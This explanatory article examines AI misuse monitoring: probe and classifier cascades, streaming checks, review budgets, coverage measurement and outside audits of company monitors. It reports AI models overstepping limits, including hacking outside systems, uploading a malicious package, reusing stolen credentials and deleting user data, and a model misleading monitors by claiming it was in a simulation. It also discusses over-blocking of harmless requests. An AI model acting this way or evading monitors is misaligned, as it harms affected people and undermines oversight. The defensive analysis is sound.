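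This probe detects a subject, while the one in the January paper detected attempts to get harmful answers. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 safeguards also began with a fast classifier that checked only whether content was about biology. Recognising a subject is probably easier than judging intent, so the first check should miss less. But it also sends on a lot of legitimate work, and the amount varies from week to week with what users are doing. A provider that filters by subject therefore needs more spare capacity in the more compute-intensive second check.

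When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most Anthropic products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. This makes false alarms less harmful, since a programmer with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a weaker one. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin for a more capable model.

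Biology safeguards have caused similar trouble. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest Fable model, released in November, still has strong safeguards in both fields. Once a check uses only about 1% of the main model's computation, harmless users' patience with false positives may well limit its use more than the price of computing does.

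### Stopping a reply partway through

A check on the prompt has to predict what the model will write. A streaming check evaluates the reply as it is generated and can cut it off partway, but the user may already have seen something harmful by then.

How much harmful text gets out depends on how often the check runs and how long it takes. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and a check runs every 50 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds. If harmful text begins just after one check, the model writes up to 50 tokens before the next one starts and another 20 while it runs:

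most text shown before a stop = tokens between checks + tokens written during a check

Here that is 70 tokens, or about 50 words. The service can instead hold back each batch until it passes the check. The user then sees only checked text, but waits 0.7 seconds for the first words.

This calculation assumes that the check recognises harmful text as soon as it reads it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how early a classifier can tell, using 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven open models. The researchers trained five classifiers on complete replies, then tested them on only the beginning of each reply. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine recall with the share of alerts that are real. With the first 30% of a reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their score on the whole reply.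 The best of them, based on Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 with 30% of the reply and 0.885 with all of it.

Thirty percent of a 500-token reply is 150 tokens, which is enough to give the person asking something useful. A classifier trained on incomplete replies might decide sooner. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier monitor of that kind that performed well after reading about 18% of a reply on average. For the most severe harms, they suggest keeping a check on the prompt as well, so that the model never starts to answer.

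Waiting for the reply before deciding whether to block it can spare many harmless users a refusal. About half the prompts in the study were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% of all prompts led any of the seven models to write something harmful. A service that rejected every suspicious prompt would mostly block requests that its model would have handled safely. However, some prompts were labeled malicious only because they tried to override a model's instructions, which isn't always dangerous. The models were also small, and the researchers didn't run a complete monitor that stopped replies, so the study can't show how much harmful text would get out in practice or how many good replies a monitor would cut short.

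A probe can score every new token with almost no compute, so a service that uses one has little reason to stop checking after the first tokens look safe.

### Are cheap checks easier to fool?

Some evidence suggests that cheap checks miss more attacks than language models do. Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to disguise harmful cybersecurity requests. Their chosen probe missed 42% of the disguised requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. They concluded that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

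The plain two-classifier cascade was also weaker than its bounty programme had suggested. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

Other results favour the probes. On a collection of known jailbreaks, Google's probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Anthropic's probe did better than the smaller separate classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. These attackers weren't trying to fool the probes, so the 1,736 hours of direct attacks on the complete system are better evidence. Participants could earn up to $35,000 but found only one serious flaw.

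Probes and small classifiers save compute in different ways, which may explain part of this. A small classifier is a weaker model than the one it protects, whereas a probe uses the full model's processing of the text, so it may pick up a meaning that a small model would miss. These results date from January 2026, though, and both attackers and models have improved since. In September, Anthropic described getting past Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

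A second check adds most when it makes different mistakes. Suppose two checks are equally good, with scores that follow the same bell curves as before, and the service averages the scores. It sets the threshold so that 0.1% of harmless exchanges cause an alarm:

| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Recall of the averaged score |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical errors) | 82% |
| 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
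| 0 (independent errors) | 99.5% |

Combining two checks helps when their errors are independent. If one check gives a harmless exchange an unusually high score, the other rarely does the same, so the service can lower its threshold and catch more harm without more false alarms. Running the same check twice doesn't help, because it repeats the same errors.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found something like this. On attack attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and it used less compute. They had trained all the checks on similar data, so the difference probably came from what each one takes as input.

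Averaging can't help with an exchange that the cheap check never sends on. A provider can partly cover that gap by also running the second, more compute-intensive check on a random share of the exchanges that the cheap one passed. If the two checks use 1 and 50 units of compute per exchange, sampling 1% would add about half a unit to the average. This would catch few individual attacks, but if someone found a reliable way to fool the cheap check and used it often, some of those exchanges would reach the second check. The provider could then use them to retrain the cheap check.

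## How should scarce checks be shared out?

A probe can check every exchange, but some checks have to be rationed. A strong model that goes through weeks of an account's history uses far more computation than a probe, and a reviewer who understands virology can read only so many cases a day. If alerts reach these checks in the order they arrive, whoever causes the most alerts gets most of the checking.

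### A separate budget for each account

Suppose a strong model can analyse 60 alerts an hour in depth. Twenty ordinary accounts cause two alerts an hour each, 40 in all, so the model keeps up. Then another account starts causing 1,000 an hour. With a single queue, the model would reach only two or three of the ordinary accounts' 40 alerts in the first hour, and an alert arriving at the end of that hour would wait more than 16 hours.

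The provider can instead give every account its own queue and have the model take one alert from each in turn, skipping empty queues. The ordinary accounts need 40 of the 60 analyses and get them. The flooding account gets the other 20, and the 980 alerts still waiting after an hour are all its own.

Taking turns works better than a fixed cap. If each of the 21 accounts were capped at a twenty-first of the capacity, the flooding account would get only about three analyses an hour. The ordinary accounts wouldn't use their full shares, so the model would be idle for more than a quarter of the hour while about 997 alerts waited.

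Even when accounts take turns, the provider has to decide what to do with the exchanges that triggered the 980 waiting alerts. If it fails open, most of the flood goes through without deep analysis, which may be what the attacker wanted. But it can now fail closed for just one account, holding that account's requests until the analysis catches up, and other users won't notice. In the earlier flood example, failing closed turned away half of all users.

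Giving every account equal turns would be unfair to a company with 5,000 employees behind one account. The provider can give large customers more turns, but it should base the number on what they have paid for or normally use. If the number rose with current traffic, an account could increase its share by sending a flood of requests.

### When one attacker has thousands of accounts

Separate budgets work only if accounts are hard to get. If the 1,000 alerts came from 500 accounts, each would cause two an hour, the same as an ordinary account. The model would take turns among 520 accounts, and the ordinary ones would again share only two or three analyses an hour.

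Attackers can spread their requests across thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Nothing in the report suggests that they were trying to exhaust Anthropic's checks. But they averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a regular user, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

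Anthropic traced the campaigns by looking for things the accounts had in common, such as network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. A provider that has linked a set of accounts can give the whole group one budget:

| How the model chooses alerts | Source of the flood | Ordinary alerts analysed in an hour, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Any | 2 or 3 |
| Turns by account | 1 account | 40 |
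| Turns by account | 500 accounts | 2 or 3 |
| Turns by linked group | 500 accounts, all linked | 40 |
| Turns by linked group | 500 accounts, 450 of them linked | about 17 |

As the last row shows, linking helps even when it is incomplete.

Linking accounts so that they share one budget of checks can group unrelated people, since students at one university may share network addresses and colleagues may share a company card. This mistake usually just makes an innocent person wait longer for a check, whereas a mistaken ban cuts them off. A provider can therefore link accounts for budgeting on weaker evidence than it would need to close them.

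Linked accounts can be hard to spot when they don't resemble each other. Anthropic reports that Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as coordinated. The company has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Making the sender pay

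Another way to discourage floods is to charge for each request in computing time. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed this for email, after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. In this early form of proof-of-work, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle needs three properties:

- Solving it takes a moderate amount of work, perhaps ten seconds.
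- Checking the answer is very quick, perhaps a hundredth of a second.
- Solving many puzzles together is no cheaper per puzzle than solving one.

In one of their puzzles, the sender gets a number *x* and has to find a number *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by a large prime *p*. If *p* is 23 and *x* is 13, then 6 is an answer, because 36 − 23 = 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes roughly as many as *p* has binary digits, or about a thousand for the size they suggested. The number *x* depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse an old answer.

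If a computer had to solve a ten-second puzzle before sending each email, someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice, but a computer working all day could send only 8,640. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated in two ways how hard the puzzle would have to be to stop spam.

First, they assumed that spammers buy their own computers. Running one cost about $1 a day, and a spammer might also want to make $1 a day in profit. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, a price they had paid in the past, the spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day. To keep a computer from sending that many, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

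Second, they assumed that spammers control a million infected computers belonging to other people. People then sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam to 1% of that volume would mean limiting each infected computer to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have to spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

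Many people send more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers use infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Legitimate customers over the daily limit | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Legitimate customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

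The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's computer can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch theirs on shortly before they write. Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof-of-work needs a gap of many orders of magnitude between what legitimate users do and what attackers do, but for email the gap was a factor of four or eight.

### Proof-of-work against AI crawlers

Proof-of-work has recently returned as a defence against programs that copy websites for AI companies. With a free tool called Anubis, a visitor's browser must find a number that, combined with a text from the site, produces a scrambled code starting with *d* zeros. Each digit of the code has 16 possible values, so:

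average number of attempts = 16^*d*

The default puzzle requires four zeros, which takes about 65,000 attempts. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated in 2025 that a crawler would need about six minutes of computing to pass the puzzle on all 11,508 sites that he assumed used the tool. He based this on a measured speed of about two million attempts a second on a free cloud computer. Each pass would last a week.

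Even so, some sites report large improvements. Duke University Libraries' catalogue normally gets about one request a second from people, but was receiving more than 40 a second when bots made it unusable. The libraries began introducing Anubis in June 2025 and found that their sites responded much faster, though they give no figure. In a forum thread, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a contributor reports 60–70% less traffic and no reports of blocked visitors. The thread covers Cloudflare's commercial protection as well as Anubis, so the puzzle may not explain the whole drop, and blocked visitors may leave without reporting it.

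The puzzle probably works because crude bots can't attempt it, which is not the reason Dwork and Naor had in mind. Duke points out that bots tend not to run JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, and a bot that doesn't run it fails however easy the puzzle is. If this explains the improvement, the benefit may fade as crawlers start using real browsers.

Ryabitsev-Prime, who runs a site protected by Anubis, reported evidence that bots were solving its proof-of-work puzzles when they required five zeros. With six, only "extremely patient people" could use the site. Each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder for everyone, including someone with an old phone. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI web agents got through every anti-bot measure tested, including proof-of-work, although technical traces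 still distinguished all the agents from human visitors.

An AI service has less use for such puzzles, because its heavy users already pay for each token. The cost that matters is the reviewer's time. If a review takes five minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each alert costs the provider $5. Requiring a puzzle that used $5 of computing would be absurd, and because most alerts are false, innocent users would pay most of the bill. The provider could take a deposit and refund it when an alert proved false, but someone would have to review the alert first.

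### Removing the resource that runs out

Sometimes engineers can redesign a system so that it no longer needs the scarce resource. In the 1990s, attackers found an easy way to make websites unreachable by abusing the way computers open a connection:

1. The visitor's computer sends a short request called a SYN.
2. The server replies, and stores a note that the connection is half open.
3. The visitor's computer confirms, and the connection is ready to use.

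In a SYN flood, the attacker sends a server many connection requests but never completes the connections. The list of half-open connections fills up, so the server can't accept genuine visitors. Lengthening the list helps only until the attacker sends enough requests to fill it again.

Instead of storing the note, a server using SYN cookies uses a secret key to turn the details of the connection into a number, which it sends in its reply. A genuine visitor's computer confirms by returning the number plus one. The server can then check the number using the key and set aside memory for the connection. If an attacker never confirms, the server has sent one short reply and used no space on the list.

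The number is too short to hold every detail, so the connection may lose some optional features that make it faster. Many servers therefore use cookies only when the list is full. Cookies also don't stop an attacker who completes each connection or sends enough traffic to fill the server's internet link.

Activation probes remove a queue in a similar way. A separate classifier has its own capacity, which a flood of requests can exceed while the main model keeps answering. A probe uses activations that the main model already computes, so a service that can answer a request needs little extra capacity to run the probe.

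Human judgement is harder to remove, but a provider can reduce the number of decisions that wait for it. When Anthropic passes a flagged request to an older model, as described in the last section, the user gets an answer without waiting for anyone to review the alert. Reviewers can then concentrate on deciding whether an account is dangerous, which they need to do much less often.

### Ignoring people who file bad reports

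Social media companies also have to review reports from the public, some of which are baseless or made in bad faith. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and lets users complain about the platform's decisions. Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to stop processing that person's submissions for a reasonable period. It also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

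A platform has to consider how many unfounded notices a person sent, their share of all the notices that person sent, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, the person's intention. The share matters because an organisation that sends 10,000 notices and gets 100 wrong is far more useful than someone who sends 20 and gets them all wrong, even though it makes five times as many mistakes.

The Act also requires platforms to publish how many suspensions of each kind they impose. To find out whether the rule protects reviewers, a platform would have to go beyond these counts and measure how much reviewing time unfounded notices took before and after the rule took effect.

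An AI provider could use a similar rule for users who appeal against every block or report harmless answers as dangerous. But it shouldn't apply the rule to its own monitors' alerts. When a platform ignores an unreliable reporter, it can still receive reports about the same content from other people. An AI monitor's alerts about an account come from that account's own traffic, so ignoring them because the last 200 were false would exempt the account from monitoring. The provider should slow the account down or review a sample of its alerts instead.

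### Keeping some reviews in reserve

A team that reads only the highest-scoring alerts cannot notice when the scores stop separating real alerts from false ones. In the earlier example of an imaginary service, reviewers can read 500 of the day's 10,090 alerts, and the highest-scoring 500 contain about 67 of the 90 real ones. If the reviewers instead read the top 450 and choose the other 50 at random from the rest, they miss only about one more real alert a day.

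On most days, the random 50 contain no real alerts. They become useful when harmful exchanges start getting low scores, for instance because an adversary has learned to produce low-scoring ones or a new kind of misuse has appeared. If there were 500 such exchanges a day, the top of the list would look the same as before, but the random reviews would find two or three of them a day.

A separate queue for the most severe harms, also suggested earlier, needn't waste reviews. If the team reserves 100 of its 500 reviews for alerts about biological weapons, and 40 arrive on a normal day, reviewers read all 40 and use the other 60 reviews for the general queue. The Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise.

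A reserve by itself doesn't help against a flood of alerts in its own category. If there are 5,000 false alerts about biological weapons, 100 random reviews would reach only about one of the other 40 alerts in that category. If the team also rotates between accounts within the reserve, and the flood comes from a single account, reviewers still read all 40. The reserve also depends on the classifier putting alerts in the right category, and a provider can keep only a few reserves. Ten reserves of 50 reviews each would leave nothing for the general queue on a busy day.

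### Checking the records later

A provider that can't check everything at once can save the records and check them when it has time. The backlog from the earlier flood would still take more than four hours to clear, but no user would have to wait for it.

Stored records can reveal incidents that were missed when they happened, but sometimes only months later. Anthropic searched for cybersecurity tests that had reached the real internet and found the three hacks mentioned earlier, which it announced on 30 July 2026. That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before anyone found out.

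Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged the 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring about this problem, but Claude did not review transcripts without signs of internet access, so the search provides little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

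A later check can also fail for the same reason as an earlier one. When Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the three main incidents, they missed the worst one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitors. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

For severe, irreversible harms, stored records can back up real-time checks but can't replace them, because finding an incident later doesn't undo it. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic has notified everyone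 affected so they can change passwords and look for further damage, but a monitor that stopped the upload would have spared them that work.

### How long should a provider keep customers' conversations?

The transcripts in that search came from Anthropic's own tests and training, so keeping them for months raised few privacy concerns. But customers' conversations may contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. Many business customers had therefore arranged for zero data retention, under which the provider discards each exchange after processing it.

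On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of someone trying hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt, an attack that single requests don't reveal. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

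These limits protected against curious employees, but customers still had to trust another company with their data. The security blog's commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* predicted that heavily regulated customers would start leaving. On 1 September, Anthropic softened the rule. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for patterns and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers got zero retention back, so Anthropic temporarily gave up the longer view of their traffic that it had called necessary in June.

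OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across related exchanges, and staff see only the type and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against an account. This is good for privacy but makes false alarms harder to recognise, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner might produce the same type of alert. Customers see the full alert and can share the content if they want to appeal.

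Anthropic's version also makes the customer pay for reviews. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. In effect, each customer gets a separate reviewing budget, so a surge of alerts at one bank can't delay reviews at another. A large bank already employs people to investigate its own staff, and they know far better than Anthropic whether an employee's request makes sense. A smaller company may have nobody free to read the alerts. If the person misusing the model also runs the company's security team, the alert goes to that person's own team.

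## How can anyone tell whether coverage is holding?

If a bank's security team finds its alert queue empty one morning, perhaps nobody misused the model overnight, or perhaps a software update cut the monitor off from the traffic. The queue looks the same either way, so the team has to measure the monitoring itself.

### What to measure

The obvious measure is the share of traffic examined, but a monitor's own log is a poor place to get it, because exchanges that never reached the monitor aren't in the log. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports METR's advice to keep an account of everything the models process and compare it with the monitor's records. On the imaginary service, one day's comparison might look like this:

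| Exchanges in one day | Number |
|---|---|
| Answered, according to the main model's records | 10,000,000 |
| Examined by the monitor | 9,200,000 |
| Skipped because they were too long | 300,000 |
| Skipped because the check timed out | 100,000 |
| Missing from the monitor's records | 400,000 |

Coverage calculated from the monitor's log alone would be 96%, but the true figure is 92%. The provider also needs to know what share of exchanges was skipped and why each one was, which it can learn only if its checks return an explicit "skipped" result. It knows how to fix the first two groups of unexamined exchanges, but it needs to investigate the 400,000 missing ones first. METR also recommends that nobody be able to run an unmonitored request without explicit approval, so that a named person is accountable for every exemption.

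Time to review is the delay between an act and when a person looks at it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped, so a provider should also record the time to intervention.

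Response time should be measured from when the misuse begins, not from when an alert arrives. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

End-to-end detection is the share of harmful acts that reach a person. If later filters discard some of what the monitor flags, then:

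end-to-end detection = coverage × recall × share surviving the later filters

Multiplying 50% coverage, 90% recall and 20% survival (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) gives 9%. Perfect recall would raise this only to 10%, while doubling survival would raise it to 18%. As with sampling, the true figure is lower if harmful acts cluster where coverage is thin.

If monitoring has a 9% chance of catching each harmful act, an empty queue is weak evidence that none occurred, because thirty such acts would all escape notice about 6% of the time. If the chance is 90%, even two would both escape only 1% of the time.

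### Eleven months with the classifiers off

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap mentioned earlier, when its blocking classifiers for biological weapons were off for about 133 million contractor exchanges. Better measurement would probably have exposed it much sooner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them.

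The cause was an error, not an attack. The setting responsible was meant only for internal use. It also stopped flags from being logged, so nobody could find a suspicious exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually did go back. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

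- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems.
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try on purpose to get harmful answers.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

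This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's recall and on a small sample of the red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of those 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Red-teaming transcripts are also the hardest to clear of misuse, because harmful requests are part of the job. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. It also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered these platforms.

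### False alarms as a sign of life

Counting flags would probably have revealed the error within a day. Anthropic's newer classifiers flag about 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day, nearly all of them false. The rate for contractors may have been different, but a working classifier would almost never go a day without a false alarm on that much traffic. A provider should treat a sudden drop in alerts as a fault until it knows the reason.

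The bank can't rely on this if its staff have only 2,000 exchanges a day with the model. It would then average one false alarm a day, and the queue would be empty on more than a third of days even with everything working.

A monitoring team can check coverage by planting test exchanges. If someone sends a known harmful example through each route every day and one doesn't arrive in the review queue, something is broken. Larger batches measure the end-to-end detection rate. If 9 of 100 planted examples reach a reviewer, the true rate is probably between 5% and 16%.

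### What companies publish about their tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both test the offline monitoring of their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain a harmful action that a misaligned model might take. GovAI examined what the two companies had published in 2026 and concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either system worked overall. It knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

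Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks got through the whole pipeline to a person. In the example above, that would mean publishing the 90% without the 20%. Anthropic has released some evidence about its later filters, such as the April test in which four of five transcripts got through, but five transcripts is a very small sample.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmful acts are obvious enough for an employee to report. A monitor that catches all 50 but only a fifth of the other 950 would score 100% on this test while catching 24% of the total.

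GovAI makes five recommendations:

1. Publish the share of outputs monitored for each type of deployment. One average could hide a type with almost no coverage.
2. Publish the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Publish the share of those that the reviewers escalate. If reviewers recognised 80% of what they saw, the 9% in the example would fall to about 7%.
4. Publish the time between an attack and its detection.
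5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

The last is the hardest to follow because nobody has many real attacks to copy, though recorded incidents help. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents alongside simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

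### METR's reviews

Outside testers can look at what companies don't publish. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes unusually deep access, including the company's code, the monitor's prompts and interviews with about a dozen staff. The researchers tried to estimate how much agent activity was monitored and whether an agent could interfere with the monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

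Coverage estimates depend on which traffic is counted and what counts as covered. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was "eligible" for monitoring. For a broader category of agent traffic from strong models, the figure was between 75% and 94%, with considerable uncertainty. Eligible traffic is traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor, so errors or overload could still keep some of it from reaching the monitor.

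METR estimated that around 10% of the eligible Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, which would put actual coverage at about 89% rather than 99%. OpenAI's staff had already found the cause, and they fixed it during the exercise. METR could give only a rough figure because OpenAI had not logged the necessary data.

In March, Blockchain News reported coverage above 99.9%. That figure was for an earlier period and may have been based on a different way of counting traffic, so it wasn't necessarily wrong at the time. But a company publishing a coverage figure should say whether it counted traffic that was supposed to reach the monitor or traffic that did, and should measure coverage again whenever the system changes.

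Some of METR's findings were favourable. The monitor returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it received everything the agent had seen.

OpenAI told METR that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company was already expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so METR's findings probably don't account for every change.

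OpenAI's current system uses activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. End-to-end figures become more important as layers are added. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the real cases it received, only 66% of all real cases would reach a person.

METR's October review of Anthropic was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that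 version would think.

### Testing monitors at a fixed alert budget

A monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a fair comparison has to limit how many harmless items each monitor may flag. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does this with about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user spreads a harmful task over several requests that each look innocent. In others, an instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as an email, is meant to redirect the agent.

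The test works as follows:

1. The monitor reads each transcript step by step and gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers look for thresholds at which it flags no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.
3. Among those thresholds, they take the one with the highest recall.

With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, the monitor's instructions made a large difference. When told to judge the intent of the whole conversation, it caught 96% of the spread-out tasks. On planted instructions, however, it had no usable threshold, because even its strictest setting flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts, in which the agent had refused to follow a planted instruction. When told to judge only the agent's actions, it caught 94% of the spread-out tasks and 99.7% of the planted instructions.

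The benchmark also tests whether the first flag comes at a useful time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On the spread-out tasks, the best version's first flag came in this window in only half of the harmful transcripts. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A human reviewer may welcome an early flag, but a service that blocked automatically would interrupt work before anything harmful had happened.

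A 10% budget is far too generous for a large service. It would mean a million false alerts a day on the imaginary service, whose reviewers can read 500. Suppose the scores follow bell curves again, this time placed so that recall is 94% at a 10% false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 94% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 41% |
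| 0.005% | 500 | 15% |

Real scores may behave better or worse than this, so a provider has to test at its actual budget. For the last row, it would need at least 20,000 harmless transcripts to expect one false alarm. The benchmark has far fewer, but a provider's own traffic has plenty.

The provider also has to choose its threshold before the traffic arrives. Pramod and colleagues chose theirs using the same transcripts they used to measure performance. When they set thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, the share of well-timed flags on the spread-out tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

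A provider can run the same frozen transcripts every week, so if recall drops, the cause is a change in the monitor, not the test. But no person or agent in a frozen transcript can rephrase a blocked request, or study the monitor and try again, so Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't measure robustness against a deliberate adversary. The transcripts are also artificial, since a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools' output.

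Nor can such a test measure coverage, because the researchers hand every transcript to the monitor.

### Should providers publish their coverage?

GovAI argues that without publication, outsiders have to take a company's word for it. US congressman Greg Casar faced the same difficulty after Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents found among 141,006 test runs. He wrote to the company, and in a follow-up letter his office asked which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

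The first search missed transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Casar was asking the right question, since a count of three incidents means little without knowing where the company looked.

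Publication can also improve monitoring. A company that has to report coverage for every kind of traffic must first list every kind, and someone compiling that list might have noticed the contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

The argument against publishing check rates is that adversaries could use them to pick the kind of traffic that is checked least. Anthropic redacted parts of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason, saying that some of the text would directly increase the risk of misuse. It also withheld commercially sensitive material if the public benefit of release seemed too small. Published figures might also end up in the training data of the models that a company is monitoring.

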